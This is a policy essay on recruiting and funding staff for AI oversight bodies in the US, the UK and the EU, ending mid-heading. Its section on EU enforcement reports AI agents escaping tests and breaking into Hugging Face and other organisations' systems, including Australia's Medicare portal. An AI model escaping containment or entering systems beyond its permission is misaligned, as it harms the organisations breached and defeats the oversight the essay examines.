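In 2022 Congress asked NSF to study a similar scholarship for AI. NSF reported in August 2024 and then chose to extend the existing scheme instead of starting a separate one. In February 2026 it invited proposals for the scheme under its new name, CyberAICorps.

The change also affects universities still on the old scheme. CyberScoop reported that OPM and NSF told them that students enrolling now would not be employable in two or three years without a significant AI background. These universities can add new scholars only if they explain how the scholars will learn skills that combine AI and cybersecurity, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026).

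The new scheme covers both the use of AI to defend networks and the security of AI systems themselves. NSF made the first awards to 14 universities in 2026, and most of the project titles focus on cybersecurity staff who can use AI. Vanderbilt's project on secure and trustworthy AI seems closer to oversight work. Separately, CyberCorps has paid for six courses on AI and security, one of them on alignment.

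A graduate who knows how attackers manipulate a model could help an oversight body test a developer's safeguards. But graduates can meet the obligation in any government cybersecurity post, and the largest past employers were intelligence and military organisations. Students who start a two-year master's degree in autumn 2026 will finish in 2028, and the number who find jobs will depend on agencies' budgets that year.

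### The federal AI hiring drive and its reversal

A government can avoid the wait by recruiting people who are already trained. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to do this quickly and launched what the White House called a national "AI talent surge". By July 2024 the White House had reported more than 200 hires. The Department of Homeland Security planned an AI Corps of 50 specialists, mainly to help it use AI in its own work. The drive therefore increased the government's AI skills but did not necessarily add many people who test or regulate models.

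President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In February, agencies dismissed thousands of probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a job and have less legal protection. People hired during the surge were among the most exposed because they had joined recently. That month, 21 staff resigned together from the former US Digital Service, a White House technology team that the administration had renamed and given to Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. On 1 March the government closed 18F, a team that built software for other agencies.

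No official count of how many surge recruits left seems to exist, so their average length of service is unknown. If 200 recruits each stay for one year, the government gains 200 years of work, compared with 1,000 if they each stay for five years, for the same recruiting effort. Those who leave early also have little time to learn skills specific to government.

Ten months after those dismissals, the same administration began recruiting technologists again. In December 2025, OPM announced the US Tech Force, with a target of about 1,000 people in its first group. Recruits are mostly early in their careers and serve two-year terms. By April 2026 the scheme had opened posts for software engineers, data scientists, product managers and cybersecurity specialists, and was also recruiting from CyberCorps, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Opens Applications for New Cybersecurity Role*. By then, OPM had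 not yet shown how many people it had hired.

If the Tech Force recruited 1,000 people every year and all of them served their full two-year terms, it would sustain 2,000 staff. If it recruited only one group, none of them would remain after two years unless agencies offered them permanent jobs. The scheme's private partner companies agreed to consider its alumni for jobs, so the scheme is designed on the assumption that many will leave. That may attract ambitious applicants, but it also means the government trains staff for those companies.

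An older scheme, the US Digital Corps, also gives early-career technologists two-year posts in agencies. *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) reports that the scheme graduated its largest class so far in July 2026. At the ceremony the head of OPM, Scott Kupor, said that "this government has starved for talent". The class joined before or during the cuts, so the number of members still in government a year later will be more useful than the size of the class.

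### Fellowships paid for from outside government

Private fellowships do not need a funded government post, because the host does not pay the salary. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with expertise in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, usually for a year or two. Fellows learn how government works, which most technologists do not know.

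In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was funding Horizon fellows in offices that were helping to write AI policy. Critics told the newspaper that the foundation was using its money to draw lawmakers' attention toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias. They also feared that the rules would favor the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the foundation. Politico later raised a similar concern about congressional AI fellows partly funded by companies including Microsoft and Google.

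Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policy goals or select applicants for their belief in long-term AI risk, and that its fellows hold a range of views. Hosts in both fellowships choose whom they accept and can ignore a fellow's advice.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that funders plant people with approved opinions, but funders still influence which subjects have staff. If a foundation pays for ten fellows on biological risk and nobody pays for any on AI in welfare decisions, Congress will probably hear more about biological risk, even if all ten are impartial. Yet removing the fellows would leave many offices relying on lobbyists for technical advice. Public money for the same placements would reduce dependence on foundations, and publishing each fellow's funder and assignment would at least let others see which subjects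 each funder supports.

Fellowships are also short. A programme that places 50 fellows a year for one year keeps 50 staff in post at any time. If half of each year's fellows then took government jobs for four years, it would eventually keep another 100 in post, but those jobs would need public funding.

### Moves between oversight bodies and AI companies

The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited staff from AI companies, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind. In the United States, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. People like them know how companies train and test models, and no public course teaches this as well as working at a company does.

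People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who set up the UK AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. Companies gain people who understand how officials think, which may help them both comply with rules and lobby against them.

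The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American banking regulators from their published CVs. More regulators left for private jobs when the industry was booming, and better-educated regulators tended to stay for shorter periods. Both arrivals and departures rose when enforcement was intense. That pattern fits the idea that firms want people who have learned complicated rules, but not the worry that officials go easy on companies they hope will hire them.

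The finding on booms is bad news for AI oversight, since AI companies are expanding quickly and Becker's theory predicts the same result. The finding on leniency may not apply to AI, because bank examiners have many possible employers, while evaluators of frontier models test the products of the few companies most likely to hire them.

An oversight body can keep staff from assessing a company with which they are discussing a job, require a waiting period before they join a company they have recently tested, and have a second team check important results. However, specialists who expect to return to industry may refuse the public job if the waiting period is long. A restriction that covers only companies whose models a person has tested would put off fewer of them than a ban on joining any AI company.

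## Why do public bodies struggle to hire people who are already trained?

Most of the people the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to hire already work at technology companies or universities. To hire them, the institute had to get round the civil service's ordinary rules on pay and recruitment, and it must still follow the rules on security vetting. Its record is the best evidence of how far a public body can fill its posts without training anyone.

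### What the institute pays

AISI pays the ordinary civil service base salary for a person's grade and adds a technical talent allowance, which staff receive as part of their normal pay, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised these rates for research engineers:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
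| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of total pay. It also accounts for the whole increase from level 6 to level 7, where the base salary stays the same. The civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff does not cover these jobs, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

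The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary and nothing on the allowance. The yearly cost of someone at level 7 is therefore

£74,605 + £70,395 + (0.2897 × £74,605) = about £166,600

The contribution would be about £20,400 higher if it applied to the full £145,000, so the offer is worth slightly less than a civil service job with an ordinary salary of £145,000.

The split between base salary and allowance in AISI's offers has changed, but the totals have not. In April 2026 AISI was still advertising level 6 with a base of £68,770, which left £76,230 of a £145,000 package to be paid as an allowance. By June the base had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount. A general civil service pay rise therefore improves a new specialist's pension but not the total salary on offer. An offer fixed in cash is an extreme case of the slowly adjusting pay that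 Arrow and Capron described.

The technical allowance still raises AISI salaries far above ordinary public pay. In July 2026, AISI offered £44,620 for a pay and reward lead, a mid-ranking post without the allowance. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, offered £45,505 to £51,241 in its vacancy *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026). If that job needs about the same experience as AISI's level 4, AISI pays nearly twice as much.

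Companies pay even more, though the gap is harder to establish, partly because they can add shares to a salary. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, told a House of Representatives hearing in July 2026 that experts in testing AI could easily make more money in the private sector, but FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports no figure from him. Pay and retention are top priorities for AISI's leaders, according to the advertisement for the pay and reward lead, which suggests that the institute's top package of £145,000 has not solved the problem.

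### Why open competition is slow

British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces the rule. Anyone eligible must be able to apply, and the panel must judge every candidate against the criteria in the advertisement.

Hiring takes time even without avoidable delays. The candidate pack for AISI director is dated 3 June 2026, and the department held an information session on 9 June for people considering applying. According to AISI, a panel would then sift the written applications, and shortlisted candidates would have an informal discussion, a take-home task and a session with staff before the final interview. Engineers face fewer stages, but those who applied to the open campaign in April could not tell when they would hear back, because the sift and interview dates were "to be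 confirmed".

AI specialists are used to much faster hiring than government offers. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) gives one week as the normal time from application to starting work. Someone who owes an employer a month's notice can hardly start that soon, but a company may well make its offer within a week. A candidate who wants the government job would then have to turn down that offer before the government panel has finished reading applications.

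### Appointment without open competition

The law allows the Civil Service Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. These appointments by exception made up 4,498 of 60,544 civil service appointments in 2024–25, or about one in 13 (Civil Service Commission, 2025).

Departments can make many of these appointments without asking, but they need the Commission's approval in advance for anyone at or above Pay Band 2, the grade of a director. The Commission applies this test to salary as well as rank, so a software engineer with no staff to manage can need the same approval as a director if the technical allowance raises the engineer's pay to a director's level. The allowance solved AISI's pay problem but meant that more of its hires could need approval.

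In 2024 AISI's parent department argued to the Commission that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and needed skills that did not exist elsewhere in government. The department and the Commission then piloted "class approvals". An ordinary exception covers one named person, while a class approval covers a type of role before the department has found anyone to fill it, so AISI can make an offer without going back to the Commission each time.

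In return, AISI must put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it has appointed. The Commission first allowed only a small number of appointments, then raised the limit after AISI improved its reporting. It also publishes the names, job titles and terms of people appointed at Pay Band 2 and above.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments for April to September 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, several engineers, a senior research scientist and the chief information security officer, all on 24-month temporary appointments. The list omits people on lower pay, so it does not show how many of the institute's technical staff were hired this way.

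The Commission says it has since extended the approach to other organisations, but does not name them. All 18 entries from outside AISI on the same list are secondments, in which someone works in government temporarily before returning to their own employer. Twelve were lawyers from private firms who spent five to eight months at the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law, and four were academics at the Foreign Office. At this level of pay, AISI was the only body using the method to hire specialists onto its own staff.

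### Who cannot pass vetting

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by being Commonwealth citizens or having permission to stay in the UK indefinitely. Visa sponsorship also depends on the hiring route. The open campaign for research engineers in April 2026 could not sponsor visas, so it could only hire people with the right to work in Britain.

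Security vetting excludes a different group, people who have not lived in the UK for long enough. Everyone at AISI has a basic check, and AISI strongly prefers people who could pass the counter-terrorist check. Some posts need the higher Security Check, and a few may need Developed Vetting, the most thorough level. AISI's careers page lists the usual requirement as at least two years of recent UK residence for the counter-terrorist check and Security Check, and at least ten for Developed Vetting. But AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a vacancy from July 2026, states that candidates for Security Check should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. Candidates would be wise to go by the advertisement, because it sets the terms for that job.

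The difference between a two-year and a five-year residence requirement affects people the British government has paid to train. A student from abroad who spends four years at a doctoral centre meets the two-year requirement by graduation but not the five-year one. The student could wait a year or find a post that needs no vetting, but a company would not ask for either.

Residence rules exist because vetting officers can't easily check someone's life in another country, and AISI handles unreleased models and advice on national security. It is harder to justify limiting a post to people who already hold clearance. In spring 2026, AISI's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* post was open only to holders of an active Security Check or higher. The person hired would lead the team that recruits from AI companies, yet hardly anyone at those companies could have applied. The post was cover for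 parental leave, so AISI may not have had time to wait for a new clearance.

### Staff and money

Two of these advertisements give different staff numbers for the institute. The one for a deputy director, which closed in April 2026, listed around 250 staff, and the one for a director in June listed approximately 200, of whom more than 100 were technical. The larger number probably included some contractors, secondees or people who had not yet started, since otherwise AISI would have lost a fifth of its staff in about two months. The June figure is better to use because it is later and describes the organisation that the new director would lead.

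The institute has more money than its salaries require. The 2025 spending review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That sum was part of a £2 billion allocation for AI, which Highways Magazine reports runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly, the institute's share would be about £60 million a year. Mint puts its annual budget at about £66 million.

In October 2026 the government added £120 million to AISI's budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state the period the money covers. Spread over the three financial years left in the settlement, it would add £40 million a year and bring the annual total to about £100 million. That £40 million would pay for 240 more people at the top of the pay scale, which is more than AISI's whole current staff. AISI will not spend everything on salaries, because it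 also has to buy computing power and has awarded over £27 million in grants to outside research teams. Even so, a lack of funded posts no longer limits its hiring.

### The American centre

The closest American equivalent to AISI has had less money, and its leaders have had little job security. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department and tests frontier models with the companies' voluntary cooperation. On 30 November 2026, WSOC-TV put CAISSI's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

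The figure has not changed since the 2024 financial year. In July 2026, however, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that half of a $10 million government loan had brought the centre's funds for the year to about $15 million. It also reported that AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. With 200 people at AISI, the American centre would have fewer than 67. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give the centre $20 million a year, said he thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million, about ten times its regular budget.

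At British rates, an eighth of AISI's £60 million would pay for about 45 people at level 7, with nothing left for computers. The centre still has some of the most respected technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. A small body with an important task can attract a few outstanding people at almost any salary, but it is hard to staff a whole organisation with people who will accept much less than they could earn elsewhere.

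Politics has made recruitment harder. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor resigned within months. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and that other staff had left. Anyone thinking of leaving a company for the centre has to consider the chance of losing the new job soon after starting, and an allowance may not make up for that risk.

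Kratsios wants a centre where specialists serve "tours of duty", similar to AISI's 24-month appointments. The American and British governments have settled on similar terms for hiring people who can earn more elsewhere, but only the British government has paid for such appointments on a large scale.

### What the British route costs

Public bodies that rely on temporary appointments have to keep replacing the people who leave. If AISI's 100 technical staff each left after two years, it would have to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. The people appointed by exception in spring 2025 reach the end of their terms in spring 2027, and AI companies will be interested in many of them. Departments can ask the Commission to extend an appointment, but auditors found that extending one without approval was a common breach across government, according to Civil Service World's *Which departments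 need to improve their recruitment practices?*.

The second drawback of the technical allowance is unequal pay, which is unusually visible because the institute publishes its salaries. A level 7 engineer earns £145,000, while the deputy director's post had a maximum of £117,800. The pay and reward lead earns about £20,000 less than the most junior engineer in the table. Managers in technology companies sometimes earn less than their best engineers too, but in the civil service the policy adviser who gets an experiment through ethical approval may sit beside the researcher who designed it and earn half as much. If advisers leave over this, the allowance will have moved the shortage from one part of the institute to another.

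The loss of open competition is harder to judge. AISI's recruiters look for people at AI companies, at conferences and in the AI safety community, so they are less likely to notice candidates elsewhere. The team can also give friends an easier hearing than strangers. The compulsory interviews and the published list reduce this risk, but outsiders still can't see who was never approached. The institute also advertises many posts publicly, which helps.

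Open competition also has weaknesses. In 2024–25, members of the Commission chaired 166 competitions for senior posts, which drew 11,744 applicants, and 74% of the people appointed were already civil servants. Candidates from ethnic minorities made up 23% of applicants but only 7% of those whom panels judged good enough to appoint. These competitions were mostly for senior managers, so they are weak evidence about hiring engineers. They do suggest that public bodies should not rely on open advertisements alone to find outsiders.

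For frontier AI testing, the trade-off seems worthwhile. A 24-month appointment limits the damage from a bad hire, and the alternative in 2024 was probably a much smaller institute. The case is weaker for posts that thousands of people could fill, such as general software engineering. Two of the 15 people on the Commission's list were listed simply as software engineers. Their work may have been highly specialised, but the list does not show this.

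### How far hiring can replace training

AISI has filled most of its technical posts with people who were already trained. Its 100 or so technical staff equal about a sixth of the 600 people McAleese counted in technical AI safety worldwide, although his count probably included many of them. AISI's shortage came mainly from low pay, slow hiring and too few funded posts, all of which the government could change within about two years. AISI has not yet solved the problem of keeping its staff.

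The institute still does some training itself. Its security vacancy from July 2026 is for a good software engineer who thinks like an attacker, with mentoring so that the recruit can learn security on the job. Hiring for ability and teaching the specialism afterwards widens the pool of candidates without a national programme, but it takes up experienced staff's time.

Another British regulator could copy much of this. Ten specialists in the middle of level 5 would cost about £1.3 million a year including pensions, and the Commission has shown that it will approve a class of roles. The regulator would still have to get agreement for pay outside the normal framework. It would also need someone who can run a technical interview, which is difficult when it has no specialists yet, though AISI's staff could sit on its panels. A medical or financial regulator would also lack the early access to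 unreleased models and close contact with the prime minister's office that help attract people to AISI.

The method works less well as more bodies use it. The October 2026 Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that act outside their instructions, and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Both will need people much like AISI's staff. If 20 regulators then tried to hire five specialists each, they would need another 100 people, as many as AISI has gathered since 2023, and would compete for them with both AISI and the companies. Some would fill their posts by taking staff from one another, so the government would be paying more for roughly the same number of specialists. Only training people or recruiting from abroad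 would increase that number.

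## What can an understaffed oversight body not do?

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger legal powers over AI developers than the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but a much smaller team for testing models. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the versatile models behind chatbots and AI agents. AISI can get access to new models only if developers and their governments allow it. Comparing the two helps show which problems more staff would solve.

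### How enforcement works

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

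The Office starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. Each request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, specify the information wanted, and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Lawyers can write most of the request, but someone who has evaluated models has to decide what to ask and notice what the reply leaves out. For example, a developer could truthfully report that its model never broke into a practice network, but not mention that the testers stopped each attempt after ten minutes.

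If the documents do not settle the question, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model directly. That takes researchers, engineers and subject specialists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, but its own officials still have to choose the experts and judge their work.

The Office then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the rules contain few fixed limits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and 21 other providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that signatories choose the safety measures they consider "appropriate" and then justify the choice. To reject a justification, an official needs to know the research well enough to show that a better method existed.

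Article 93 lets the Commission order changes to a model, restrict it or have the provider withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To use these powers, it needs lawyers to write decisions that will survive a court challenge and engineers to check that the provider's fixes work.

The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given it serious and substantiated grounds for concern. If its AI Office has too few evaluators to assess models and can't pay someone else to do so, the Commission can't give that order, however many lawyers the Office employs. The Commission could still fine a company for withholding documents.

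### Staff and pay at the AI Office

A Commission official said in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI safety team, which oversees the most capable models, had 38 people, and the regulation and compliance team had 34. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the safety team at 36, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40. These counts probably describe the same team on different dates.

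The Office had 125 staff in late 2025 and now has 145, above its goal of 140, so anyone who calls it understaffed is arguing that the goal was too low. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice made that argument. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, they proposed 100 full-time staff for the safety unit, more than two and a half times its present size, and 200 for all work on implementing the Act. The Office's 145 staff are not all doing that work, because the total includes teams that promote AI research and its use for social benefit. The two teams that mainly enforce the Act have 72 people in total.

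The Commission has asked for 38 more posts. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes this expansion as already under way, but Soares said it still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks want 160 enforcement staff by 2030.

The Office has also struggled to fill the posts it does have. Gardhouse and colleagues cite reporting that slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance nationalities delayed appointments, including senior ones. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so the head of the Office, Lucilla Sioli, ran it, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecoms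 policy but not on AI safety. He should know how to get a difficult decision through the Commission, but it is less certain that specialists at AI companies will want to work for someone from outside their field.

Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical jobs at the Office and at several competitors, including METR, an American research organisation that evaluates frontier models.

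| Employer | Base salary (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| AISI | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000 |

The company figures are only a rough guide because they come from salary websites, where people report their own pay. Comparing base salaries also overstates the gap, since many EU staff receive allowances and are exempt from national income tax. Even so, the best-paid technical specialist at the Office has a lower base salary than the worst-paid one at AISI. The Commission pays by grade, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* blames those rigid pay levels for much of the delay in recruiting.

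### How many people an evaluation takes

Gardhouse and colleagues question whether the AI Office can oversee the full range of agent risks, and they compare its safety unit with METR. METR has about 30 staff and works almost entirely on the harm that frontier models could do when they act as agents. The Office's safety unit is only slightly larger, but it also has to cover biological weapons and mass manipulation, write guidance and negotiate with companies.

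If four main risks (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation) each needed a team of METR's size, the unit would need 120 people, more than the Code's drafters asked for. This probably overstates the need, because METR develops new methods that the Office could reuse, and one test of an agent's behaviour on a computer network can provide evidence on both cyberattacks and loss of control. Gardhouse and Oueslati also work for The Future Society, a think tank that campaigns for full enforcement of the Act, so they have a reason to stress the shortfall.

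The number of staff needed depends heavily on how thoroughly they check each model:

people needed = models a year × risks per model × months of work per risk ÷ 12

Suppose ten developers each release three major models a year and the Office checks each model for four risks, making 120 checks a year. If each check takes two person-months, with one person reading the developer's report and questioning its staff, the Office needs 20 people. If each takes eight person-months because the Office designs and runs its own tests, it needs 80. The current 38 staff could spend just under four person-months on each check, if they all had the right skills and did nothing else.

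### What the Office has done so far

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents model providers and is more likely to have seen the letters. One set went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

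The second set was much easier to prepare. An official can see at once that a summary is missing and can send nearly the same letter to every company. The answers on safety take longer to deal with, because each one describes a different model and different tests.

The Commission made further requests after companies disclosed a series of incidents over the summer. In July, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic admitted that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The Commission contacted both companies in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. On 6 November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

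Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the extra questions to reporters in Lisbon. She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The replies arrived on 24 November (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January.

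In four months, the Office has used its power to request information but has not announced any evaluation, order or fine. Some politicians find this too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was not at the level he would like. Understaffing is one possible reason for the slow pace, but four months is short for a new regulator, and Virkkunen said the first steps are always requests for information. The Commission may also have been cautious because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the Office has still not evaluated any model a year from now, understaffing will be a more convincing explanation.

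The Office has opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The two reporting channels should help a small team learn of problems without searching for them, but officials still have to investigate what people report.

### National authorities

The AI Office enforces only part of the Act. It oversees general-purpose models and AI systems that a company builds on its own model or puts into a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities enforce the rules for other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams.

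Article 70 requires each of the 27 member states to name these authorities and give them adequate money, equipment and staff. The authorities must have enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI technology, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. The article gives no number, so a government can claim that a handful of people is enough. Few people know more than two or three of these subjects well, so even a small country will probably need a team.

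The deadline for naming the authorities was 2 August 2025. About a year later, Gardhouse and colleagues found that member states were still deciding how to structure their market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale, and how many people these would employ. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of fully staffed authorities. Such a count would be more useful than a list of named authorities, because a government can name an existing regulator without hiring anyone.

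Germany's draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for its national body, more than the 72 people in the AI Office's two enforcement teams, but the German staff would also run a help desk and a scheme in which companies test new systems under supervision. National authorities and the AI Office will recruit from the same small group of specialists.

The EU has postponed most of its rules on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which gives national authorities more time. If a country opened an apprenticeship now on Singapore's timetable, it would have graduates in spring 2028, after the first date but before the second.

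Other duties already apply, including a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. National authorities and the AI Office both have to enforce it (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). Much of this work depends more on investigators who can trace an app's owner than on people who can evaluate a frontier model.

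### What the law does not reach

The agents escaped during tests, and Uuk notes that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers such escapes, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about its reach.

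Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development, and to report serious incidents. The Commission could therefore argue that an escape during a test counts as a failure to assess risk, even if the test itself is exempt. More lawyers would help the Office make this argument, but the courts will decide whether to accept it.

Several other gaps have little to do with staffing. A provider has to report a serious incident only if someone can establish a causal link to the model, which is difficult when an agent uses tools from several companies. Developers also make many judgements that they don't have to disclose, such as when to stop testing. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes a public classification of these choices so that officials can compare developers. Without this information, a larger team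 would still rely on what each developer chose to report.

In some cases the developer does not have the information either. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A security company executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine said that an OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose this. A regulator cannot get information from a company that does not have it, although it can punish the company for poor monitoring.

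The state of safety research also limits oversight. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from AISI. The institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). An inspector can confirm that a developer uses the best available method, but not that the method will work on the next model. Hiring more inspectors would not improve the methods, though more researchers might eventually do so.

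### Computing power and access to models

Testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office will get it, whereas AISI has priority access to Britain's national supercomputers. A shortage of computing power can change the results of tests as well as slow them down. AISI found in March 2026 that models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers gave them a larger computing budget. If the Office can run only short attempts, it may conclude that a model can't do something that a well-funded attacker could get it to do. Renting commercial cloud computing would help, but it carries security risks when the tests involve sensitive data or special access to a model.

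The clearest evidence that staff are not enough comes from the UK. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing new frontier models. AISI had specialists and enough money to hire more, but neither could get it access to the blocked models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The magazine does not state how long the block lasted or which models it covered. In August, Dagens PS reported that American export restrictions had stopped Anthropic's Mythos model because of concern about its hacking abilities. Those restrictions may have been part of the same policy.

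While the block lasted, AISI's staff could still do research and build tests for later use, but the delay in testing mattered. An oversight body that tests a model before release can tell the developer about a dangerous ability while the developer can still fix it. A test two months after release can only inform people who already have the product.

The EU, by contrast, can legally demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. But if a company's own government forbids it to share the model, the company would have to break either that government's rules or the EU's. The EU could then ban the model from its market, but that would reveal nothing about the model. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, which would give officials closer access but would require many more staff. Three people at each of ten developers would take up 30 of the safety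 unit's 38 staff, and the American government could refuse to admit them.

### New York's attempt

A block on foreign testing bodies does not apply to an American state. In November 2026 New York launched a state AI research centre at Binghamton, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), with a remit to test frontier systems independently (Daws (2026), *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*). The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November.

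Registration is cheap to run and helps because a regulator can't inspect a company it does not know about. The RAISE Act also applies to large developers, whereas the EU's strictest rules apply to models above a certain capability. Officials can establish a company's size from its accounts, without evaluating its models, which suits an office with few technical staff. But, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, a small company can also release a dangerous agent.

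Even with registration, the centre will need developers' cooperation or a legal right of access to test their models, as well as computing power and people who can design evaluations. A university could help supply those people by training students on real tests, which few public programmes do. Binghamton will have to compete with METR and AI companies to hire experienced evaluators to teach them.

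### Can a small team oversee a few developers?

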